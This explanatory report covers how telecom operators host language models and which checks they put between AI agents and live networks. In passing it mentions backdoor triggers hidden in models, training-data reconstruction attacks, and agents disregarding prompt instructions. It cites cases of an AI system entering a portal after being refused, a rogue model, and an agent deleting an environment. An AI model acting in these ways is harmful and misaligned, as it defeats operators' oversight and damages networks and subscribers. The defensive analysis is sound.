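Operators can use a closed model through its developer's public interface or through a cloud provider whose contract keeps the data in a specified region and bars the provider from training on it. They can run an open model on their own premises. In a mixed arrangement, software classifies each request by sensitivity and sends it to an internal or external model.

| | Closed, public interface | Closed, contracted region | Open, on premises | Mix by sensitivity |
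|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Everything staff send leaves, under the provider's general terms | Data leaves the operator but stays in the agreed region | Data stays inside | Only requests the software judges harmless leave |
| Capability | Newest general models | Mostly the same models, sometimes later | Weaker general models, but operators can train them on telecom data | Depends on where each request goes |
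| Cost | Per use | Per use, often with a minimum commitment | Machines and staff, however little the operator uses them | Both kinds |
| Control over updates | The developer changes and retires versions | The same, with notice if the contract requires it | The operator decides | Split |
| Responsibility for security | The provider secures the model; the operator controls what staff paste | Shared; the operator sets access rights | The operator, for everything | The operator, including for the sorting software |

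A contracted region reduces exposure but doesn't remove it. Bose and Adyapak list badly set access rights, failures in the separation between a cloud provider's customers, and exposed logs of agents' actions. Logs can also be exposed on premises. An operator that loads its manuals, tickets and network maps into one searchable store creates a valuable target wherever the model runs.

Open models can also run in the cloud. Microsoft and Red Hat offered OTel 2.0, AT&T's open telecom model, from the day of its release. An operator that uses a hosted copy discloses as much as it would with a closed model.

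Control over updates matters because operators test a model before they rely on it. At launch, AT&T expected to update OTel 2.0 every week and advised users to use one fixed version, according to *OTel 2.0 LLM 31B IT*, Hugging Face's copy of the model's documentation. A fixed version keeps behaving as it did in the operator's tests, but it still has any weakness discovered later. When the developer of a closed model retires a version, the operator has to repeat its tests on the replacement.

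### One fault ticket in four arrangements

Suppose a clinic calls its operator at 09:10 to report dropped calls. The ticket and its attached records, all invented here, contain:

- the caller's name, phone number and SIM ID, and the clinic's address
- alarm 4417 on 12 base stations, starting at 09:05
- a map showing that all 12 connect through one router
- the router's filter rules, including one added at 21:05 the evening before, which blocks ports 319 and 320
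- a page of the supplier's manual, which explains that alarm 4417 means a base station has run on its own clock for 12 hours and can no longer stay in step with its neighbours

Neighbouring 5G base stations usually need to share an exact clock, and many receive it over the network through those two ports. The new rule blocked the clock signal. The base stations kept time by themselves for 12 hours, then drifted and began to interfere with one another. The fix is to remove the rule. Finding this fix requires the map, the filter rules and the manual page, which are all confidential, but it does not require the caller's name.

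| Arrangement | What the operator strips out | What the model can still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, public interface | Identities, address, site names, map, filter rules, manual page | Twelve base stations failed together, so they probably share a cause, such as power, fibre, a software update or a clock |
| Closed, contracted region | Identities, plus the manual page unless the supplier agrees | The 12 share a router, and its filter changed 12 hours earlier |
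| Open, on premises | Identities, because the diagnosis doesn't need them | Everything, if the model is good enough to connect the evidence |
| Mix by sensitivity | All confidential material, but only from questions sent outside | The same as on premises, plus general suggestions from a stronger model |

The public model produces a reasonable checklist, but an experienced engineer would already know it. Software can recover some of the lost value by replacing names with codes, such as "site 1" and "router A", and restoring the names in the reply. The prompt can then show that the 12 sites share a router without identifying the router. Codes don't help with the filter rules, because diagnosing the fault depends on the actual port numbers. An engineer could send just the line that blocks the ports, but anyone who knows which line to send has nearly diagnosed the fault.

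A strong model in the contracted region might recognise ports 319 and 320 as the standard ones for clock signals without the manual. A weaker model on premises has all the evidence but may fail to link a 09:05 alarm to a change made the night before. The choice between the two depends on whether better reasoning makes up for not having the manual.

An on-premises model may also be unable to process all the evidence at once. Models process text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. Khalifa University's open model TelecomGPT-R1 can handle about 8,000 tokens at a time on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, the kind of processor that runs AI models, according to Hugging Face's *TelecomGPT-R1*, a copy of its documentation. If each base station's log has 200 lines of 20 tokens, the 12 logs total 48,000 tokens. The operator would need more GPUs or software to shorten the logs, and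 that software might remove the line that matters.

The mixed arrangement, in which confidential requests stay on a model inside the operator and the rest go to an outside one, depends on how accurately software sorts the requests. If staff and agents make 2,000 confidential requests a day and the software recognises 99% of them, the other 20 still leave the operator. Questions that the inside model writes for the outside one also need checking, because the inside model has read the whole ticket and may include a site's name.

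Some trouble tickets can't be diagnosed once the cell data is removed. If a subscriber complains of poor coverage on the way to work, for example, engineers need to know which cells the phone used.

### What running a model costs

AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. According to GSMA Intelligence, its software weighs speed, cost and the quality each request needs, then picks the most economical of several open models. AT&T claims that this has cut the cost of running its models by up to 90%, but it gives no baseline for that figure, which may describe only its best case. The listed criteria don't include the sensitivity of the data, though an operator could add that to the same software.

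At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, 45 billion tokens a day would cost $135,000, or about $49 million a year. Saving half of that would pay for a large AI team.

A smaller operator may not save money by running its own model. Suppose it rents two GPUs at $2.50 an hour each ($43,800 a year) and employs two engineers to maintain the model ($300,000 a year in total), for a combined $343,800. The agents in FaulT-Bench cost between $0.20 and $1.44 per investigation, so the operator would have to run between about 650 and 4,700 investigations a day before its own model became cheaper. GSMA Intelligence argues that operators smaller than AT&T would save proportionally, but the engineers' salaries don't fall with the number of tickets.

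Those engineers would have to watch for faults that the server doesn't report. AT&T's current documentation for OTel 2.0, republished by the hosting company FriendliAI, warns that on some AMD processors a wrong setting can make the server return garbled text while reporting success. If someone points the server at the wrong folder, it may run Google's original model without showing an error. AT&T suggests checking for this by asking the model what it is.

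### AT&T's OTel 2.0

AT&T released OTel 2.0 in July 2026. Powell's article for GSMA, *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, describes it as Gemma 4 31B, Google's open 31-billion-parameter model, trained further on about 400 billion telecom tokens. AT&T gives the figure as about 440 billion.

The training set was some 29 times larger than its source material, about 15 billion tokens of documents that GSMA collected from 3GPP, ETSI, the ITU and four other bodies. The set is larger because AT&T used other models to turn these documents into questions, answers and exercises. In some exercises, the right response was to decline because the supplied documents didn't contain the answer. Red Hat's training method confined changes to the parts of the model that mattered least to its existing skills, so that it would keep those skills as it learned about telecoms. According to Red Hat, AT&T prepared the data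 on Microsoft's cloud but trained the model on its own premises. Other operators could divide the work in the same way, processing public documents in the cloud and private ones on their own premises.

OTel 2.0's training data contains almost none of the material that makes hosting a confidentiality question. FriendliAI's copy of the documentation lists what AT&T left out:

- performance measurements and records of failures
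- signalling data from the 5G core
- suppliers' command manuals
- operators' network designs and configuration records
- ticketing and change-approval systems

These omissions allow AT&T to publish the model. They also mean that OTel 2.0 may be able to explain what 3GPP requires of a base station's clock but not what alarm 4417 means. The clinic's operator would have to supply the manual page through RAG or train the model further.

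Powell recommends the model for troubleshooting and network configuration, among other uses. AT&T is more cautious. It hasn't tested whether the model can follow an operator's step-by-step maintenance procedures, even on emulated equipment, or tested it on tasks judged by whether the network works afterwards. It also used no telecom examples when training the model to call tools.

### The Open Telco AI leaderboard

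GSMA, Khalifa University and Huawei's Paris research centre launched the Open Telco AI Leaderboard in November 2024, according to Middle East AI News (*Open Telco AI Leaderboard Release 3 launched at MWC Barcelona*). The current version has seven tests. TeleQnA, 3GPP-TSG, TeleLogs and TeleTables cover telecom knowledge, standards and fault diagnosis. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) describes the other three as covering radio engineering calculations, Open RAN interfaces (which let operators combine equipment from different suppliers) and the source code of an open-source base station. Four of the seven tests are multiple-choice.

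| Date | First place | Average score | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6% | 5 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 (closed) | 62.9% | 4 |
| 22 June 2026 | TelecomGPT-R1 (open) | 89.6% | 7 |
| July 2026 | OTel 2.0 (open) | 91.7% | 7 |

The tests changed, so the scores aren't comparable from row to row, but the order of the models is informative. In January, GPT-5.2 scored seven points higher than the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, based on a calculation from GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*. By July, the top three were all models that their developers had adapted to telecoms. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), an August paper, reports that even a 9-billion-parameter version of the model of the same name averaged 82.1%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (75.6%), Claude Opus 4.6 (73.3%) and GPT-5 (71.9%).

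These are the closed general models in Khalifa University's published comparisons, and their developers have since released stronger ones. GSMA had tested GPT-5.2 in January, so GPT-5 was already out of date in June.

The comparison may also be uneven. Khalifa University gave TelecomGPT-R1 the relevant table with each TeleTables question, but it is unclear whether the closed models also received the tables. In the original TeleTables experiment, providing the table raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 51 points. A gain of that size on one of seven tests adds about seven points to the average. If the closed models answered without the tables, this would account for about half of TelecomGPT-R1's 14-point lead over Gemini.

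OTel 2.0's exact score is also in doubt. GSMA Intelligence reports 91.74%, but Google Cloud gives the same figure for a much smaller Gemma model that AT&T tested during development, so one source has probably confused the two models. A score above 90% is still plausible, because AT&T's own run of 1,700 test questions gives 92%.

The organisations behind the leaderboard also have a stake in it. GSMA supplied the documents used to train the model that took first place in July, and AT&T lists Powell and two other GSMA staff among the contributors. Khalifa University, which helped found the leaderboard, held first place in June. The test questions are public, so developers can prepare for them, and Khalifa University organised its training examples around the same four kinds of reasoning that it uses to group the tests. This does not make the scores false, but operators should repeat the comparison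 on their own past tickets and include current closed models.

### The Nvidia survey

In the chip maker's 2026 survey, 89% of respondents said open-source models and software were important to their AI strategy. Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers* attributes this to "89% of telcos" and compares it with the 40% who planned to use open-source tools in the 2025 survey. This comparison makes interest in open models appear to have doubled in a year.

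The 89% figure is weaker evidence of operators' views than it appears, because operators gave only about a quarter of the roughly 1,000 responses, according to NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*. The rest came from a group that included software suppliers, equipment makers and consultants, according to Computer Weekly. The share of operators who agreed could be anywhere from about 56%, if every other respondent agreed (0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 56% = 89%), to 100%.

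The two surveys also asked different questions. The 40% in IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia AI-RAN survey results; AI inferencing as a reinvention of edge computing?* (2025) is the share of network operators planning to use open-source tools, up from 28% in 2023. The newer survey asked whether open source is important, and an operator can agree with that without planning to use it. Its question also covered open-source software, which runs much of the industry's equipment whether or not an operator uses an open language model. Fierce Network's account has a more useful figure: 42% of operators plan to develop AI in-house, up from 37% a year earlier. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that result, because operators that build their own models need to buy or rent GPUs.

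### The case for open models

Powell, GSMA's director of AI technologies, told Fierce Network that he didn't want operators "outsourcing everything to the hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. He argues that open models give operators control, let them build in their own limits on what a model may say or do, and protect them from losing access.

His strongest argument is about access. He points to recent efforts to restrict certain closed models. A developer or government can cut off a service much more easily than it can withdraw a file that an operator has already downloaded. However, this protects only the version the operator holds. AT&T built OTel 2.0 on Gemma, so a better successor depends on Google or another company continuing to publish open models.

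Powell's argument about guardrails is partly right. An operator can check a closed model's inputs and outputs and limit its tools, so many guardrails work with both open and closed models. But only an open model lets the operator freely change the model's own behaviour, as AT&T did when it trained OTel 2.0 to decline unsupported questions. Powell also cited an incident in which open models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, helped deal with a rogue OpenAI model. The incident shows the value of having a second model available, but not that an operator's guardrails would have prevented it.

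GSMA and its partners benefit if operators accept these arguments. AT&T and the chip maker AMD are founding supporters of the Open Telco AI initiative, and AMD supplies GPUs for it. Still, some operators have acted on the same reasoning. Powell said SoftBank and China Telecom have built their own models on open ones and use GSMA's tests to evaluate them.

### The case for closed models

The strongest general models are closed, and the leaderboard may understate their advantage in a NOC. An agent there has to choose tools, read the results and revise its conclusions, which none of the seven tests requires. On NIKA, which does require this, GPT-5 identified the cause about ten times as often as the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Specialised training might close much of that gap, but AT&T hasn't published results for OTel 2.0 on this kind of task.

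Powell also told Fierce Network that general models are not getting much better at interpreting standards or finding radio faults. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than version 4.5 on TeleLogs, which contradicts his claim. His colleague Naresh Chouhan has acknowledged the progress.

Vendors of closed models also supply the staff who run them. Powell himself says that very few AI researchers work for operators outside the United States and China, which leaves operators in Africa and parts of Europe and Asia with little knowledge of how to build such models. Analysys Mason's *Telco AI Readiness Index* (2026) adds that operators' departments work in isolation and each hold their own data. Such an operator might run an open model with outdated software and carelessly managed access rights, and so protect its data less well than a large cloud provider would. Bose and Adyapak warn that internally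 hosted models are also vulnerable if operators don't isolate and monitor them.

Many operators have chosen outside providers. Google Cloud is the most common AI partner in the public programmes of 50 operators, according to TeckNexus' *AI Agents in Telecom*. Deutsche Telekom runs RAN Guardian in production on Google's closed Gemini models. The system uses network inventory and coverage data, so the company evidently accepts that arrangement for some information about its network. It also takes part in GSMA's Open Telco AI initiative, so it is interested in open models too. In late 2025 Powell recommended combining general models for broad reasoning with specialised ones for precision.

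### Chinese base models

Developers usually build open telecom models on someone else's general model, and the new model's name may hide its origin. A university in Abu Dhabi built TelecomGPT-R1 on Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Featherless AI's *OTel-LLM-8.2B-IT* (2026) shows that one of AT&T's own earlier models uses Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. OTel 2.0 uses an American model.

Running a Chinese model on premises doesn't send data to China. The model is a file of numbers, and the operator's own software does the calculations. Both TelecomGPT-R1 and OTel 2.0 come in the safetensors file format, which stores only the numbers, whereas some older formats could also carry harmful code.

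Hidden behaviour is hard to rule out. A developer could train a model to work normally until a particular phrase appears, then recommend a harmful command. Nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters and confirm that they contain no such trigger, and ordinary tests would probably never include the phrase. Further training on telecom documents might not remove it. This risk applies to any developer's model, open or closed, but some governments already bar Chinese suppliers from parts of their networks because the Chinese state could put pressure on them. No public evidence shows such a trigger in Qwen, a Chinese model. Operators can limit the damage by restricting the tools a model may use, which also protects them from ordinary mistakes.

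A government might also extend its restrictions from equipment to models. An operator could then replace Qwen with another open model fairly easily, since it would still have its documents and training examples. The operator would have to repeat its tests, and any diagnosis tool that depended on the old model's behavior might need changes.

People who repackage a model are also part of its supply chain. Copies of OTel 2.0 and TelecomGPT-R1 circulate under other accounts and on commercial hosting sites. Recording the exact version, as AT&T advises, lets an operator confirm that it has the file AT&T released, but doesn't show what Google or Alibaba put into the model during its original training.

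### Models that remember their training data

Fine-tuning on an operator's own tickets would fill the gaps in OTel 2.0, but models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data. Bose and Adyapak describe attacks that use a model's replies to reconstruct the data or to work out whether it included a particular record. A model trained on tickets therefore needs the same protection as the tickets. An operator that shared it with a partner, or let a customer chatbot use it, might disclose subscribers' names and movements.

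RAG carries less of this risk because the tickets stay in a separate store. If a subscriber exercises the GDPR's right to erasure, staff can delete the ticket, whereas removing its influence from a fine-tuned model may mean retraining the model. It makes sense to fine-tune on material that rarely changes and doesn't identify anyone, and to retrieve the rest.

Differential privacy is the most rigorous way to protect data during training. It adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the finished model. In the simplest definition, a training method has privacy level *ε* if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. At *ε* = 0.01 the factor is about 1.01, so the model reveals almost nothing about whether a given record was in the training data.

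Telecom data weakens this guarantee because one subscriber produces many records. For a phone that appears in 1,000 of them, the limit becomes *e*^(1,000 × 0.01) = *e*^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. Developers can treat all of a person's records as a single unit, but this requires more noise. Bose and Adyapak note that the noise already makes models less accurate, particularly on technical telecom questions.

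### Anonymised and synthetic data

Removing names doesn't make location records anonymous. If an operator with a million subscribers and 1,000 cells replaces each name with a random code, the records still show where each phone spends its nights and working days. There are 1 million possible pairs of night and workday cells, or one subscriber per pair on average. Subscribers cluster, so some pairs fit hundreds of people, but many fit only one. A colleague who knows where that person lives and works could pick out the rest of their movements. Bose and Adyapak call anonymisation of telecom data brittle for this reason, and because the records keep accumulating.

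Shorter extracts are safer. One hour of records from one cell, with new codes in each extract, reveals little about anyone and is enough to investigate many radio faults, but it wouldn't show a problem that builds up over weeks.

Operators and researchers can share synthetic data because it consists of software-generated records that resemble a network's but describe no real subscribers. TeleLogs, with its simulated drive tests, is the best-known example in telecoms, and GSMA lists Nvidia software for generating such data among its initiative's resources. Synthetic data can still disclose something about an operator if its developers start from real records. GSMA describes TeleLogs as "seeded from real network traces", and anyone who generates data from their own network's traces should check that no site names or addresses remain.

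Synthetic data also contains only the faults that its designers thought of. A generator that produced only cut fibres, overloaded cells and badly tilted antennas would not produce a filter rule that takes effect 12 hours later, so a model trained on its output would have no example of the clinic's fault. Operators could add the fault after seeing it, but to diagnose it the first time, the model needs that morning's alarms and the previous evening's changes from the real network.

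## Checks operators put between a model and the network

Nobody can yet tell by inspecting a language model which of its proposals will be wrong, so operators rely on checks outside the model. Some checks stop a bad change before it reaches live equipment, and others limit the damage afterwards. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report from an alliance of mobile operators, recommends most of the checks described below. It predicts that operators will accept highly autonomous networks only if they can trust the AI as much as they trust a skilled engineer.

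The filter rule behind the clinic's dropped calls shows how a mistake can get past these checks. The rule blocked the ports that carry the clock signal, but the base stations ran on their own clocks for 12 hours before anything went wrong. An agent could have written the same rule after incorrectly classifying the ports as unused.

### Permissions

An agent with read-only tools can't change a setting, even if it hallucinates or reads a hostile ticket, but it can still mislead an engineer who can make changes. If an agent has to make changes itself, operators can give it narrow rights. Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, propose registering each agent as a separate user under NACM, the access rules that accompany NETCONF. An operator could then let an agent read and update one part of a router's configuration but not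 delete anything. Their draft is a discussion paper for a research group linked to the IETF, not a standard.

Permission to delete deserves separate controls. Amazon's agent Kiro caused a disruption by deleting an environment. Li and colleagues explain that engineers on optical networks already treat deleting a channel as high-risk because they might remove someone else's, so they do it at night. NGMN recommends giving an agent each permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it when a timer expires, so that the agent never has the broad, permanent access an engineer has.

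A limit on an agent's access works only if the agent has no way around it. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) cites an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after the portal had denied its first request. Operators therefore need to enforce permissions on the equipment itself, because an agent can disregard an instruction in its prompt.

Deutsche Telekom restricts its agents further. Ahmed Hafez, who leads its network strategy, told a conference that an agent can choose only from a finite list of safe actions, according to TelecomTV. But an action that is safe once may be unsafe when repeated. Restarting one registration server is routine, while restarting all of them together could produce a queue like AT&T's. The list also needs limits on how often an agent may use each action and on how many machines.

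Permissions would not stop the filter rule if editing filters was part of the agent's job.

### Configuration checkers

A schema check would also accept the filter rule, because it is valid configuration. The next step is a program such as Batfish, which checked the repairs in the Cornetto test. Batfish needs only the routers' configuration files, so it never touches live equipment. An engineer can use it to find out whether a machine on the public internet could reach the subscriber database, or whether any packet would travel in a loop. It can cover every destination, whereas test messages cover only the routes that someone thinks of trying.

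In the design by Cui and colleagues, agents can call Batfish as a tool. An agent that chooses when to call a checker can also skip it, so it is safer for the software that loads changes to run the checker every time. Bilal and colleagues include mandatory checks in their definition of autonomy, describing each level by the tools an agent may use to read data, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass.

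Batfish could report that the filter rule blocks ports 319 and 320, but blocking them was the agent's intended change. The result would count as an error only if someone had written a requirement such as "clock traffic must reach every base station". Because Batfish models routers and switches but not the functions of a 5G core, it also wouldn't detect that a slice has different names in two core databases.

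Checkers usually examine the finished configuration and can miss problems that occur during deployment. Bilal and colleagues point out that deploying a correct configuration can itself cause temporary failures. If two routers have to change together and one changes ten seconds early, traffic between them may be lost for ten seconds, even though a checker would approve both the old and the new configuration.

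### Swisscom's outage and the validator

A test on a digital twin can cover the whole network, rather than a few laboratory machines. The best-documented telecom example comes from Swisscom, Switzerland's largest operator, with more than 6 million mobile customers and 10,000 antenna sites. *Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza et al., 2025), a white paper by Cisco and Swisscom employees, describes how a routine change disrupted Swisscom's service.

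Swisscom tests changes on physical equipment in a laboratory. One change, meant to improve traffic routing, passed these tests. It let two routers pass on routes between the core of the network and the part that gathers traffic from the edge. Routers choose the route with the lowest metric, a number attached to each route, but the new configuration failed to copy one of these metrics. Without it, routers can choose a roundabout path over a shorter one, and in this case they forwarded traffic in a loop. The laboratory tests had not covered the effect on another service that depended on the change.

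Swisscom and Outshift, Cisco's unit for new products, then spent four months building a system to catch the same fault. It handled the original change like this:

1. Software loaded Swisscom's inventory, configurations and live measurements into a graph that links devices to the services and customers that depend on them.
2. An engineer described the change in plain language in the ticket system.
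3. One agent searched the graph for everything connected to the two routers and estimated what the change could affect.
4. A second agent wrote tests for those risks.
5. A third agent copied the latest snapshot of the production network, applied the new configuration to the copy and ran the tests, using a formal verification tool.

The verdict was "FAILURE". After a correction based on the test report, the change passed, and the software attached the full record to the ticket.

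This is the supplier's account of one fault that the developers already knew about. The passing rerun shows that the system doesn't reject every change, but the white paper reports no results for other changes, so readers can't estimate how many faulty changes it would miss or how many good ones it would block. In a shorter account, Outshift by Cisco says the partners are still exploring how to bring parts of the system into operations. The two accounts also cite the research firm Gartner differently. The white paper attributes over 80% of network problems to configuration and change management, while the shorter account attributes 80% of critical outages to people and processes, with over half tied to changes and configuration.

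It is also unclear how much the language models contributed, since the agents chose what to test but a formal tool did the verification. Checking every change for loops is a standard use of such tools, so a loop check on the same copy of the network might have blocked this change without an agent. The agents would be more valuable for finding dependencies that nobody had written a rule for. But if the agent that plans the tests overlooks a dependent service, it leaves the same gap as Swisscom's laboratory did.

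### What a digital twin leaves out

A twin copies only some of the network's behaviour. A twin that calculates routes contains no clocks, so the filter rule would pass. Even a twin that ran copies of the base station software would have to simulate 12 hours of operation to reveal the fault. A twin would have needed to simulate 125 million phones registering at once to predict how long AT&T's recovery would take. Twins also reproduce errors in the operator's records, for example when staff rerouted a link years ago without updating the inventory.

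Optical networks have a more specialised kind of twin, which, according to Li and colleagues, operators use mainly to estimate signal quality before they change a live network. An engineer who adds a channel checks that capacity is available, calculates a route and wavelength, estimates the signal quality, enters the commands at night, and confirms that the existing channels still work. This usually takes several hours. Li and colleagues propose adding agents to this procedure, which would leave the existing checkpoints in place. Their paper is a conceptual framework and doesn't measure how often such agents make mistakes. Estimating signal quality would also do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong channel, because the remaining channels could all look healthy.

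### Human approval

A person may know things that no system has recorded. Cui and colleagues mention planned maintenance, exceptions for particular customers, and how much risk the operator tolerates. An engineer who remembers that the base stations get their clock through that router would reject the filter rule, but one who doesn't might see only a sensible rule that closes unused ports.

Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation*, built a working system with an approval step on an Open RAN testbed in Singapore. A robot dog with a 5G camera walked through an area where two indoor cells overlap. The researchers had deliberately misconfigured the handover settings, which determine when a device switches cells, so the robot's connection kept jumping between the two and its video stuttered.

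OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini received reports of these events in batches. It could use restricted tools for up to about five rounds to search logs and read the configuration, but it couldn't change anything. It found that the switches came from signal differences of less than 1 decibel and proposed less sensitive settings. An operator approved the settings, separate software loaded them, and the video became much steadier.

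The experiment shows that the design works from end to end, but it did not test whether the approval step catches mistakes. It used one planted fault, which the model diagnosed correctly, and the operator never saw a bad proposal, such as settings so insensitive that they keep a phone on a weak cell. A proper test would mix good and bad proposals and count how many of the bad ones operators approved.

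In the paper's sample dialogue, the model recommends raising the offset setting to 4 decibels and the operator replies "Approve", but the system's confirmation message gives the offset as 6. That could mean 6 decibels, or 3 if the software uses 3GPP's half-decibel steps, but neither matches the approved 4. The dialogue is simplified, so it and the confirmation message may come from different runs. Such a mismatch would matter on a live network, and an operator can rule it out by having the loading software store a digital fingerprint of the approved file and refuse any other.

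Cui and colleagues would show the approver the model's reasons, a confidence score from 0 to 100, a forecast of what will happen without the change, and a risk level. They concede that confidence scores alone aren't enough. They also leave open how to prevent automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it) and how to keep approval from becoming a formality. For high-impact changes, they make human approval the final authority.

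### Releasing to a few sites first

After approval, the operator can do a canary release, which means loading the change at a few sites and watching them before loading it at more. This catches faults that appear quickly and affect many users.

Suppose an operator tries a change on ten sites that each handle 1,000 calls an hour, and 0.5% of calls normally drop. The ten sites would then drop about 50 calls an hour, give or take 7, if the change had no effect. A change that doubled the rate would bring the total to about 100, which would be obvious within the hour. If the change instead broke calls only for one phone model that makes 0.1% of calls, it would add about ten dropped calls, which would look like ordinary variation. On a network of 20,000 such sites, the same fault would cut off about 20,000 calls an hour. Counting dropped calls separately for each phone model would expose the fault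 sooner.

The filter rule would pass a canary release unless staff watched the sites for more than 12 hours. Some changes can't be tried on a small part of the network first. An operator can retune ten antennas out of thousands, but a change to a central database affects every subscriber at once unless the operator has divided them between separate copies of the core.

NGMN suggests that operators introduce agents in the same way, running a new agent under supervision or on a small part of the network, then widening its role as its record improves.

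### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring software compares measurements before and after a change and raises an alarm if they get worse. It can miss faults in rarely used services. A single site may go days without an emergency call, so a change that broke only emergency calls could go undetected for that long. Operators can place test calls instead of waiting for real ones. Spare equipment also hides faults. In the NIKA incident with the blocked routing messages, backup routers carried the traffic, so every connection test succeeded even though the network had lost some of its protection against the next failure.

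NETCONF has an option to automatically roll back a change that isn't confirmed within a set time, ten minutes by default. This protects well against a change that cuts operators off from the device, since they could no longer send the command to undo it.

The timer would have expired long before the filter rule did any harm. Staff could still remove the rule by hand, and the clocks would recover. But rollback wouldn't restore deleted subscriber records, just as it didn't clear AT&T's queue of phones.

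Operators also have to monitor the agent. NGMN recommends a kill switch that staff can operate and that also triggers automatically, for instance when a service measurement crosses a limit. The switch should shut the agent down in an orderly way and save its logs, because an abrupt stop could leave a partial change, like those in Orange's experiment.

### The audit log

A log of changes might be the quickest way to find the filter rule, though it doesn't stop a faulty change. When the 12 base stations failed at 09:05, an engineer could have listed every change to their shared router and found the one made the previous evening.

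Cui and colleagues want the log to record who approved a change, the final command, the model and prompt, and the identifiers and versions of the documents that the agent retrieved. Those document records would help after an incident like the one at Amazon's shop, where an AI tool passed on advice from an outdated wiki. The draft's sample data format has fields for the generated configuration, the confidence score and the operator's decision, but none for the retrieved documents. It also has only three decisions (approve, modify or reject), while the draft's text includes a fourth, defer, for an engineer who needs more evidence.

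Logs show what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. Hafez told TelecomTV's conference that Deutsche Telekom's agents record each action and its result. Many systems also store the model's own explanation, but FaulT-Bench showed that a well-supported explanation can still be wrong.

### How many faulty changes get through

A short formula gives a rough estimate of how well the checks before loading work together:

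faulty changes that get through = *n* × *p* × (1 − *v*) × (1 − *h*)

*n* is the number of changes, *p* is the share that are faulty, *v* is the share of faulty changes that automatic checks catch, and *h* is the share of the remaining faulty changes that people catch. The table starts from BT's 11,000 changes a week, and its other figures are assumptions.

| Situation | *n* per week | *p* | *v* | *h* | Faulty changes that get through |
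|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11,000 | 2% | 90% | 80% | 4.4 |
| Ten times as many changes | 110,000 | 2% | 90% | 80% | 44 |
| The same, with better automatic checks | 110,000 | 2% | 99% | 80% | 4.4 |
| The same, with reviewers in a hurry | 110,000 | 2% | 99% | 40% | 13.2 |

Raising *v*, the share of faults the automatic checks catch, from 90% to 99% cuts their misses by nine-tenths, but a tenfold rise in the number of changes cancels that gain exactly. If the extra work also halves the share of faults that reviewers catch, three times as many faulty changes get through as at the start.

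Better automatic checks also do little to reduce the reviewers' workload, because most changes were already correct. In the third row, the software blocks 2,178 faulty changes and passes the other 107,822 to the reviewers.

The formula underestimates how many faulty changes get through if people tend to miss the same faults as the software, because it treats *v* and *h* as independent. Suppose that 80 of 100 faulty changes have obvious errors and 20 have subtle ones, such as an address pool that overlaps with another service's. The automatic checks catch all 80 obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones, so *v* is 90%. Reviewers working without the software would catch 76 of the obvious errors and 4 of the subtle ones, so *h* is 80%. The formula predicts that 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 faulty changes will get through. But the reviewers see only the 10 subtle errors that the software missed and catch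 a fifth of them, so 8 faulty changes get through, four times as many as predicted.

Reviewers may also look less carefully once they see that a change has passed the automatic checks. They can look more carefully if the checks give them useful information, as Swisscom's test report could by listing the services that a change affects. Operators should therefore measure *h* on the changes that reach reviewers, not on faulty changes in general, whether the reviewer is a person or a language model.

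### Approval fatigue

In the first row of the table, about one in 490 of the changes that reviewers see is faulty, compared with one in 4,900 in the third row. At the third row's rate, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each change would see a faulty one about every ten weeks. As the automatic checks improve, reviewers go longer without finding a fault.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered pictures, much as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Frequent false alarms can also make people less careful. Hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many of the alerts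 were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss a warning that matters.

Neither study involved network engineers. Bilal and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both treat the problem as important for networks, but the draft by Cui and colleagues contains no measurements and lists the problem as an open question. NGMN also reports that existing frameworks give too little guidance on how engineers should receive, check and override agents' decisions. The clearest telecom evidence is AT&T's 2024 outage, in which staff skipped a compulsory review.

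Operators could review fewer changes more carefully. Suppose software flags the riskiest 1% of the 110,000 weekly changes, and these 1,100 include 11 of the 22 faulty changes that the automatic checks missed. Reviewers with enough time catch 80% of the 11, or about 9, so about 13 get through. Hurried reviewers who looked at everything let through the same number with almost 100 times the work.

These checks depend on sorting changes accurately by risk. Cui and colleagues propose basing the risk level partly on the model's confidence score, so an agent that was confidently wrong would lower the risk level of its own mistake. The length of a change is no better a guide, because the tiny faults planted in Cornetto had disproportionately large effects on traffic. A better measure is the number of subscribers who depend on the equipment, which operators can get from their own records.

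Operators could also add changes they know are faulty to the review queue and set the loading software to refuse them. This would keep reviewers alert and measure *h* directly. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into baggage scans.

### Speed, and operators' own rules

The main argument against requiring approval is that human oversight of major decisions adds delay and can prolong faults, as NGMN says. According to Geelen, Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian needs only about a minute to manage a major event. If an engineer took an hour to approve a correction, the crowd might already have left.

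The speed of some network automation is a poor reason to let a language model act alone. NGMN puts the quicker control loops in the RAN at between 10 milliseconds and one second, which is too fast for any approval. But specialised software with a narrow task runs those loops, and NGMN expects agents to handle slower, more complex decisions.

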